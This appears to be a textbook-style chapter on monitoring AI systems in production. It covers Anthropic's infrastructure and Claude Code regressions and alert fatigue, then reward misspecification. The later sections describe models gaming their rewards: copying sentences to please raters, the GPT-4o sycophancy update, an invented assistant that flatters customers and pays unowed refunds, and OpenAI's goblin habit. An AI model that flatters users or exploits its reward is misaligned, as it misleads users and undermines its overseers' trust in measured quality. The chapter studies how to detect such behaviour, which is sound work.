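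On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change sent more short requests to the long-text servers, and a fault that had affected one request in 125 now affected up to one in six. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

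The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up the model sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

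The third fault involved the compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip. Claude writes by computing a probability for each possible next token and drawing one at random from the likeliest. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and had added a workaround. This happened because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones. In a simplified, invented example, one step records the highest probability as 0.4012, while another rounds the same token's probability to 0.4004. A filter that keeps only tokens that reach the highest probability then discards the token it should keep.

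In August 2025 engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), this method returned completely wrong tokens. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It then switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method.

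### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its benchmarks did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes a wrong line of code may correct it later, and a benchmark that scores only the finished program will record a success. Spot checks were also likely to miss the first fault. If engineers had tried 50 random requests while 0.8% were being misrouted, they would have had a 67% chance of finding no misrouted requests.

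Anthropic also tested changes on small canary groups, but its postmortem does not explain why the changes passed. One likely reason is that a canary measures the effect of the latest change, and the load-balancing change did damage only because of a routing fault more than three weeks old. Complaints jumped on the day of that change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. The three faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, so they looked like random deterioration. On 9 September, Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two separate faults as resolved, while the postmortem eight days later reported three.

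Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported. These limits protect users, but they kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The routing fault is a partial exception, since engineers can count short requests on long-text servers without reading them.

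Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service and to build tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn criticising the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single pieces of code. Such a test could compare the fast method's choice of token with an exact calculation, but it would have had to cover many batch sizes because the method failed only at some of them. After three changes to Claude Code in 2026 each affected a different slice of traffic, Anthropic promised more gradual releases in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

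Continuous live tests might not have found the routing fault early. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a test that sends one request an hour would reach a wrong server about once every five days. Engineers would need to target each type of server with test requests.

### How the average hid the first fault

Anthropic published the share of misrouted requests but not how much worse the answers were, so the quality figures here are invented. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of requests well, but only 40% of those sent to the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.008 × 40 = 0.32 percentage points, from 80% to 79.68%.

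With p = 0.8 and d = 0.0032, the sample-size formula gives 16 × 0.16 / 0.0032², or 250,000 answers before the fault and another 250,000 after it. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves the score by more than a percentage point, about four times as much as the fault does.

Comparing the two types of server is far easier. The difference is now 40 points and the average of the two rates is 60%, so the formula gives 16 × 0.24 / 0.4² = 24 answers from each type. Each set should come from 24 different users, because sticky routing could otherwise fill it with one person's conversation. A random sample would need about 3,000 requests to include 24 from the wrong servers, but engineers can pick them out directly if each trace has a server stamp.

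In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the average score in this example would have dropped by 6.4 points. Comparing about 700 answers from before the misrouting began with 700 from that hour would be enough to detect the drop. But the test requests would have to pass through the same routing as customers' requests, because a benchmark that engineers run directly on a correctly configured server would keep scoring 80%.

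The shop should therefore split its results by the parts that handled each claim, as well as by version. Uber's monitoring tool, for example, can split results by region or by the program that made the request. Splitting by version alone would not have revealed Anthropic's first fault if the old and new versions were both sending requests to the wrong servers.

Testing more groups brings more false alarms, just as testing more features does in drift tests. Suppose a firm has five models, three types of chip and four server configurations, or 60 combinations. Testing each at the 5% limit would give an average of three false alarms per round, so the firm needs to divide that limit by 60. The 16 in the formula then becomes about 35, and detecting the 40-point difference takes 52 answers per group instead of 24. All 60 groups together need about 3,100 answers, far fewer than the half a million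 needed to detect the change in the average.

Smaller differences take far more answers to detect. To find a group whose quality has dropped from 80% to 75%, the firm would need about 2,400 answers per group at the stricter limit, or more than 140,000 in all. It could make comparisons this fine only for the groups affected by recent changes.

The firm also has to choose the right groups in advance. If it grouped its results by model and chip but not by server configuration, each group would still mix the few bad answers with many good ones. A simple rule against sending short requests to long-text servers would have raised an alarm on 5 August without any labels, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

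## Handling alerts and complaints and tracing the cause

An alarm or a run of complaints suggests that something is wrong but usually doesn't show the cause. Finding the cause can take days, and the system keeps making bad decisions in the meantime, so engineers should limit the harm first.

### From alarm to repair

Suppose the invented shop usually gets 20 complaints a day about its refund assistant, and one Tuesday it gets 38. Chance alone would rarely take the count above 30, so staff read all 38 to confirm there is a problem. In 18 of them, the assistant had refused a refund on the grounds that the 30-day return limit had passed, though the customer's parcel had arrived less than 30 days earlier.

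The shop next estimates how many customers the problem has affected. The traces contain 60 refusals under the 30-day limit that day instead of the usual 15, so the assistant has probably refused about 45 customers wrongly, and most of them have not complained. To limit the harm, the shop has staff decide every claim that the assistant would refuse under this rule, which takes five hours a day. The shop had introduced prompt 24 the evening before, so it also goes back to prompt 23, but the wrong refusals continue.

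Engineers then try to reproduce the fault by rerunning the 60 claims with payments switched off, and the assistant again refuses nearly all of them. To isolate the cause, they restore the previous version of one part at a time. Restoring the old language model makes no difference, but with the old order feed the assistant approves 45 of the claims. The new feed fills in missing delivery dates with order dates, so parcels seem to have arrived earlier than they did.

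After repairing the feed, the shop pays the 45 customers and adds a check that would have caught the fault. The check raises an alarm if the order date and delivery date are the same for more than 1% of orders. Engineers should run it on Tuesday's data to make sure the alarm goes off.

### Rolling back before finding the cause

The shop was right to restore the old prompt, even though the new one turned out not to be the cause. Suppose an alarm suggests that the assistant is wrongly paying 50 extra claims a day, or $3,000, and that finding the cause will take two days. If there is a 30% chance that yesterday's release is the cause, rolling it back now saves an average of 0.3 × $6,000 = $1,800. If two days without the new version would cost the shop $200, it should roll back. Even at a 5% chance it should do so, because the average saving would be $300.

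Rolling back is a bad idea if the new version closed a security hole, or if the old one cannot read data the shop now stores in a new format. The shop can instead limit the harm by, for example, sending the doubtful claims to staff. Before any rollback, engineers should save the traces and a copy of the faulty version, or they may be unable to reproduce the fault.

Microsoft's engineers often end an incident without fixing its cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the serious incidents by changing code. They ended 15.2% with a rollback and 22.4% with an improvised measure, such as blocking a user who had got round a limit.

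Another 19.7% of the serious incidents ended without action by engineers, so an improvement after a rollback is weak evidence that the rollback worked. The shop can test whether the rollback caused the improvement by running the saved claims through both versions.

Chen and colleagues also found that engineers ended incidents faster when they had a written troubleshooting guide. This may be partly because teams write guides for familiar faults, which are easier to deal with anyway.

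### Alert fatigue

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the shop runs 50 checks every hour and each gives a false alarm once in 200 runs. That makes 6 false alarms a day, or 180 a month. If there is one real fault a month, an engineer who spends 20 minutes on each false alarm will spend 60 hours on false alarms for every real fault. People in this position tend to stop responding, which engineers call alert fatigue.

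*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of this work. It is based on interviews with 18 machine learning engineers in 2021 and 2022, each lasting 45 to 75 minutes. All the engineers were responsible for models in regular use, in fields such as banking, advertising and self-driving cars. The researchers recruited the first few through their own contacts and later ones through online communities, and by the 16th interview they were hearing the same themes again. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so they mostly concern older kinds of model.

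Six of the engineers described on-call rotations, in which one person is responsible for a model for a week or two. That person opens a ticket for each fault and writes a report at the end of the shift. An engineer who worked on recommender systems said, "You typically ignore most alerts", and guessed that 90% needed no immediate action. The engineer could recall only one alert in years that had required somebody to get up at night. In one advertising team, new engineers were so overwhelmed by false alarms that they spent their first shifts watching a colleague.

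Some teams silenced their alerts, so they could miss a real drop in quality. Experienced engineers preferred to read the alerts and filter them mentally, because even false alarms gave them a sense of how the system was doing. Another engineer said the hard part was choosing the alert limits, since nobody knew where to set them. When the person who had set them left, colleagues could not interpret the limits.

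One firm was building a model that would hide an alert if engineers had rarely acted on that type before. This could create a feedback loop in which tired engineers ignore a useful type of alert and the model learns to hide it. The shop could instead sort its alerts by how much harm a delay would do. An alert that payments are 100 times their correct value should wake someone, while a small shift in claim values can wait for a daily list. The shop should also record how many alerts of each type led to a repair.

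Repairing a model was slow, so the engineers often added hand-written rules to correct its output. One team's model failed to recognise the name of Egypt's president because people spell it in many ways. An engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings, rather than relabelling the training data. A team with a customer service chatbot blocked any suggested reply that mentioned a time of day, because the model invented opening hours.

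Such rules accumulate, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. Anthropic ran into this risk in 2025, when removing an old workaround exposed a fault that the workaround had hidden. Each rule should therefore have a note of the fault it corrects and a test for whether that fault remains.

Newer studies broadly agree about alerts, though none measures how many alerts engineers ignore. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries. About a third answered an open question on difficulties. Of the difficulties they named, 40% concerned extra work, including false alarms, and 31% concerned setting up the monitoring, including choosing limits. About 40% of all participants said that finding and ending a problem took three days or more.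 The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues found that detection is now largely automatic, while people still do much of the investigation and response.

Microsoft's records, which are better evidence than recollections, show that 11.0% of the incidents reported by monitors in its generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in its other services. These figures are consistent with the engineer's guess of 90%, because an alert can be genuine without being urgent, and many alerts never become incidents.

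### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that lowered the quality of Claude Code, its programming tool. They also affected two related products, but not Anthropic's API. Anthropic published its account of the changes on 23 April.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less careful answers |
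| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Prompt line limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. A message in the program explained the change, and most users kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change after users said they would rather have better answers by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

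The deletion of earlier reasoning was a programming fault. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can see at each turn why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic also keeps a temporary cache of the processed conversation, which reduces the processing needed for the next request. After an hour without activity, the cache has expired and the system has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to shorten that one request by leaving out old reasoning.

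Instead, once a session had been idle for an hour, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Each deletion also meant the next request could not use the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

### Why the causes were hard to find

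Anthropic began to investigate complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together the complaints looked like a general and erratic decline. A programmer who never left a session idle for an hour could get hasty answers because of the lower effort setting but would not encounter the bug that deleted reasoning. From 26 March to 7 April, a programmer who did leave a session idle could have both problems. After Anthropic restored the effort setting, sessions with deleted reasoning continued to perform badly for three more days.

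The deletion fault had passed human and automatic code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how messages queued on Anthropic's servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers who tried the public version often saw nothing wrong. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

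Engineers can avoid some of this trouble by recording in each trace which experiments a session belongs to. They could then compare idle sessions with and without the display change. They could also write a test that simulates an hour passing, sends three messages, and counts the blocks of reasoning before each reply. The count should drop once and then grow again, but with the faulty code it stays at one.

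Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the fault but Opus 4.6 did not. However, engineers already knew the code had a fault, and the account does not include how many false warnings either model gave.

### Finding the harmful line

The last change was a line in Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every session. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so the line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality.

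During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, with a wider set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out.

Anthropic did not publish this test's size or scores. Suppose the pass rate is 70% without the line and 67% with it. With p = 0.685 and d = 0.03, the sample-size formula for comparing two groups gives 16 × 0.685 × 0.315 / 0.03², or about 3,800 tasks for each version. If "3%" means 3% of the original score, the pass rate falls only to 67.9%, and each version needs about 7,800 tasks.

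Engineers can manage with fewer tasks by giving both versions the same ones, because then, as in shadow running, only the disagreements matter. If D is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, the number of tasks needed is about

n = 8(D − d²) / d²

The 8 replaces the 16 because each task now gives one difference, instead of two separate results that both vary.

| Versions disagree on | Only the version without the line passes | Only the version with the line passes | Tasks needed |
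|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 23% | 20% | 3,800 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 1,800 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 880 |
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 440 |

If the two versions' results were unrelated, they would disagree on 43% of tasks, and pairing would not help. Pairing helps most when both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. A model's answers also vary from run to run, which adds disagreements, so engineers can run each task several times with each version and compare the averages.

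Testing many lines in turn also produces false alarms, as testing many features for drift does. Anthropic's result is less likely to be due to chance because the drop appeared in both Opus models. Removing the line also had little downside, so Anthropic did not need to be certain.

Removing one line at a time can miss harm that several lines cause together. If two lines both ask for short replies, removing either one may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic blamed the length limit "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing every pair of lines in a 20-line prompt would take 190 comparisons.

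Anthropic has since promised to test every change to this prompt on each model separately. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets.

### Complaints as evidence

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. The company credited users who had sent reports through the program or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. By 14 April, nine days before the company published its full account, the Fortune article *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) had reported widespread complaints. Rajesh Jethwa, of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev that the company's account appeared roughly seven weeks after the first change.

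Microsoft also depends heavily on people to notice faults. Customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the incidents in its generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. Only 6.6% of these reports were false alarms, a lower share than for the automatic monitors. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so their monitoring was probably less complete. A report that becomes an incident ticket is likely to be more reliable than an angry post online.

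The number of complaints is a poor measure of the size of a problem. In the invented shop, 18 of the 45 wrongly refused customers (40%) complained. If a newspaper article prompted 80% of them to complain, the shop would get 36 complaints from the same fault. Customers who wrongly received money would still not complain. Some waves of complaints have also had no confirmed cause. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that the company denied making significant changes after release.

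The shop should therefore use complaints mainly to find claims worth investigating. Each complaint should include its trace number, so staff can sort complaints by symptom and by version. They can then estimate how many customers have the problem by searching all the traces, as they did for the 30-day limit.

Even measurements that seem to confirm a decline may measure something else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites tests by the security firm Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare different models, so they are little help in judging whether Claude Code got worse in March.

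### An outside analysis of session logs

The most detailed complaint was an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session logs from 30 January to 1 April. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) says that Claude produced the analysis from one heavy user's data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the same figures to Stella Laurenzo, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links her to the GitHub complaint.

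In the logs up to 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files per edit, but from 8 to 23 March it read only 2.0. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it more than six times as often. The analysis concluded that Claude was reasoning less because of a change Anthropic introduced between 5 and 12 March, which hid Claude's reasoning from users.

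Anthropic's account supports the claim that Claude reasoned less from early March, because the company lowered the default effort on 4 March. The forgetfulness and odd tool choices that users reported in late March also fit the deletion fault. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny on Hacker News, rejected the claim about hidden reasoning. He said the change affected only the display and that the missing text had probably influenced the analysis.

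His objection does not explain the earlier part of the decline. According to the analysis, the typical length of Claude's reasoning was already down about 67% in late February, when the logs still contained the full reasoning. None of the three changes in Anthropic's account had happened by then. Cherny pointed to another change, on 9 February, which let Opus 4.6 set the length of its reasoning. He said this generally works better than a fixed allowance, and Anthropic did not list the change as a cause.

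The logs provide little support for the analysis's further suggestion that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. After the reasoning was hidden, its estimated length was about 18% lower in the evening and at night than during American working hours. Anthropic says it never intentionally makes its models worse.

The user's own work also changed in early March, from at most three sessions at a time to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. New projects may need a different mix of reading and editing. The number of files read per edit dropped from 21.8 in the first week of the logs to 6.3 in the second, before any of the changes that Anthropic or Cherny named. InfoQ wrote that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the logs end 15 days before the company added the length limit.

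## Finding behaviour that training rewarded by mistake

Anthropic could fix its Claude Code problems by restoring old settings and correcting code. That doesn't work when every part of the system works as built but the model has learned unwanted behaviour because its training rewarded it.

Suppose the invented shop trains its language model on the ratings customers give after each reply. Customers who receive money tend to give high ratings, whether or not the shop owed it to them. After enough training, the assistant refunds nearly everyone. No program fails, and the average rating, which the shop uses as a proxy for good service, goes up.

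### How ratings become a reward

An early experiment at OpenAI shows the steps. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of fiction in a happy tone.

The model first wrote four continuations of each passage, and a paid rater picked the most positive one. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks. It gives each continuation a score r, and its predicted chance that the rater picks continuation b is

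P(b) = e^r(b) / (sum of e^r over all four continuations)

If the reward model scores four draft replies in the invented shop 2, 1, 0 and 0, it gives the first a 61% chance of being the rater's choice and the second a 22% chance. If the rater picks the second, training raises the second reply's score and lowers the others.

In the last step, called reinforcement learning, the language model writes new text, the reward model scores it, and a training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. For the happy continuations, 5,000 human choices guided 2 million practice continuations, or 400 per choice, so any mistake the reward model picks up from the raters affects the language model many times. The raters also disagreed often, with two of them picking the same continuation 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

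### The penalty for straying from ordinary text

A language model that trains only for a high score can end up writing nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a program that scored how positive a text was, the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage and y is the continuation. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would write y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and training has made a continuation 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.3 points.

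The model that maximises this reward writes each continuation with a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r/β). If the original model would write two continuations equally often, their scores are 1 and −1, and β is 0.5, the trained model should write the first e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the second. Gibberish stays rare because its ρ is close to zero.

The penalty is still common. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that it is usually used to stabilise training, keep the text fluent and limit how much the model exploits flaws in the reward. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) calls such exploitation "overoptimization", a term it credits to Gao and colleagues (2022).

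The penalty does little to discourage bad behaviour that the original model already shows. Suppose the original model flatters the customer in one reply out of five. A model that always flatters has made such replies about five times as likely, so it incurs a penalty of 0.1 × log 5, or 0.16 points. If customers reward flattery with half a point, flattering every time still raises the model's total score.

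### The reversed sign

While reorganising their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which included a penalty for straying from ordinary text. The same fault also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, so the two reversals cancelled out for that term, and the model trained for low scores while staying close to ordinary text. If only the reward's sign had been reversed, the model would also have trained to move away from ordinary text and would probably have written gibberish.

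| | Effect of the raters' score | Effect of straying from ordinary text | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | Higher is better | Costs points | Happy and fluent |
| Whole reward reversed | Lower is better | Earns points | Incoherent |
| The actual fault | Lower is better | Costs points | As bad as possible, but fluent |

The raters' instructions determined what "as bad as possible" meant. Raters were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never pick it, even if it was cheerful. The reward model learned to give such text very low scores, which the fault turned into high rewards. The language model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent.

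Careful rating made the result worse than careless rating would have, because random choices would have given the reward model no preference to reverse. If raters were still judging new samples during the run, each explicit text they rejected made further explicit text more likely.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, so that any rater could stop the training.

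An automatic check could also have caught the reversed reward. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed raters two continuations from the original model and two from the model in training, to see how often the new model won. If the two models are equally good, the chance that the new one wins at most 4 of 20 comparisons is below 1%. A model that writes only explicit text would have failed such a test within minutes of rating. A chart of the reversed reward would still have risen, as in a healthy run.

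### A reward with no fault in the code

The same researchers had a milder problem when they trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but said nothing about copying. The models trained only on ratings learned to copy whole sentences. In the news summaries, 98% of sentences came straight from the source.

Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for the news articles and 96% for the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues considered two explanations for this preference. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and 29 of the 30 news summaries they checked were accurate. Raters may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers concluded that the raters had judged something other than the quality the model was meant to learn.

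Asking the same raters which model they preferred would have detected the reversed sign, but it made the copying look like a success. The share of copied sentences, which a program can count, revealed the copying immediately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and explained the training in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

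OpenAI trains its models on several weighted rewards at once, such as rewards for correct, safe and popular answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

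An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. A customer claims a refund after the shop's 30-day limit. The shop scores each possible reply by combining a staff score with the customer's rating.

| Reply | Staff score | Customer rating | Reward if ratings count for 20% | Reward if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Refund the shop does not owe | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

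Neither score changes between the last two columns, but a different reply gets the higher reward. This happens once customer ratings count for more than about 43%.

OpenAI's offline tests before release, including those of the model's behaviour, generally had good results. In the randomised comparison, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the good results, and it released the update.

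The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the comparison preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. The employees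 spoke from memory and OpenAI had its reputation to protect, but in both accounts people had doubts and the measurements outweighed them.

Going back one version did not fully solve the problem. The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. In March he had also received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

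OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when a randomised comparison looks good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

### What later measurements found

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported large reductions in sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. In early live comparisons, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

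The live figures come from random samples of real replies, so they are better evidence than the results from the fixed set. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If similar graders produced both the reward and the results, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well with those graders.

An independent study supports this, at least for open flattery. Kirgis and colleagues held long simulated conversations with both models through the ChatGPT website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that the average intensity of overt praise was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5.

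Klem and Peters looked for subtler forms using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts where other users had blamed the poster, they checked whether a model endorsed the poster's feelings or conduct, softened its criticism, or accepted the poster's version of events. They also presented 1,000 quarrels from both sides and counted how often a model told both people they were not at fault.

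They ran these tests on the consumer websites and through the APIs, the connections that programmers use to reach the models.

| Product | Sycophantic on the website | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These percentages probably overstate the problem, because softening a criticism can be ordinary tact. The difference between the columns is more informative, because it shows that for three of the four products, a firm that tested only the bare model would underestimate how often its customers see softened criticism. The study could not determine which feature of the websites caused the difference.

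A fixed test can also become too easy. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", older models tended to agree more when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", while newer ones tended to agree less. When the user instead wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. A test that used only the "right?" wording would tend to miss this effect in newer models.

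For one model, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on". The size and even the direction of the first effect depended on how Parikh worded the neutral question, so neither number is a general measure of sycophancy. Still, a firm that used only the "right?" test would conclude that it had fixed its model's sycophancy. Parikh recommends changing the wording with each new release.

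### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an odder habit to a reward. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

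Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose in ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per reply with that personality as without it.

An instruction in the system prompt to use playful language explained part of this. To find the other causes, OpenAI compared outputs with and without creatures that the model had written for the same training task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with creatures.

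OpenAI had given this reward only for replies in the Nerdy style, but during training, mentions of creatures also became more common in other replies, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped them spread. The reward made the mentions more frequent, some of the model's outputs became examples for later training, and the next model learned the habit from them. Many of GPT-5.5's training examples mentioned goblins or gremlins.

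OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without that personality. OpenAI instructed its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction, which also covered raccoons and pigeons, was public before OpenAI explained it.

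Only OpenAI has given an account of the cause, and the comparison of scores does not prove how much of the habit came from the reward. But the habit's concentration in one personality, its growth during training and the higher scores are all consistent with OpenAI's explanation.

### Checks during training and before release

The shop should track some behaviours that are not part of the reward. If it rewards high customer ratings, it can measure how many claims the assistant pays, how often it praises the customer, and how long its replies are. Once a measure becomes part of the reward, as OpenAI's sycophancy score did, the shop needs a second measure of the same behaviour, one that training does not use.

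Staff should also compare the reward with new human judgements as training goes on. In this invented run, 90% of the test claims are valid. At each stage, staff compare 200 pairs of replies, one from the original model and one from the model in training, without knowing which model wrote which reply.

| Training steps | Average reward | Staff prefer the model in training | Claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
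| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 64% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1.3 | 66% | 91% |
| 3,000 | 1.7 | 51% | 97% |

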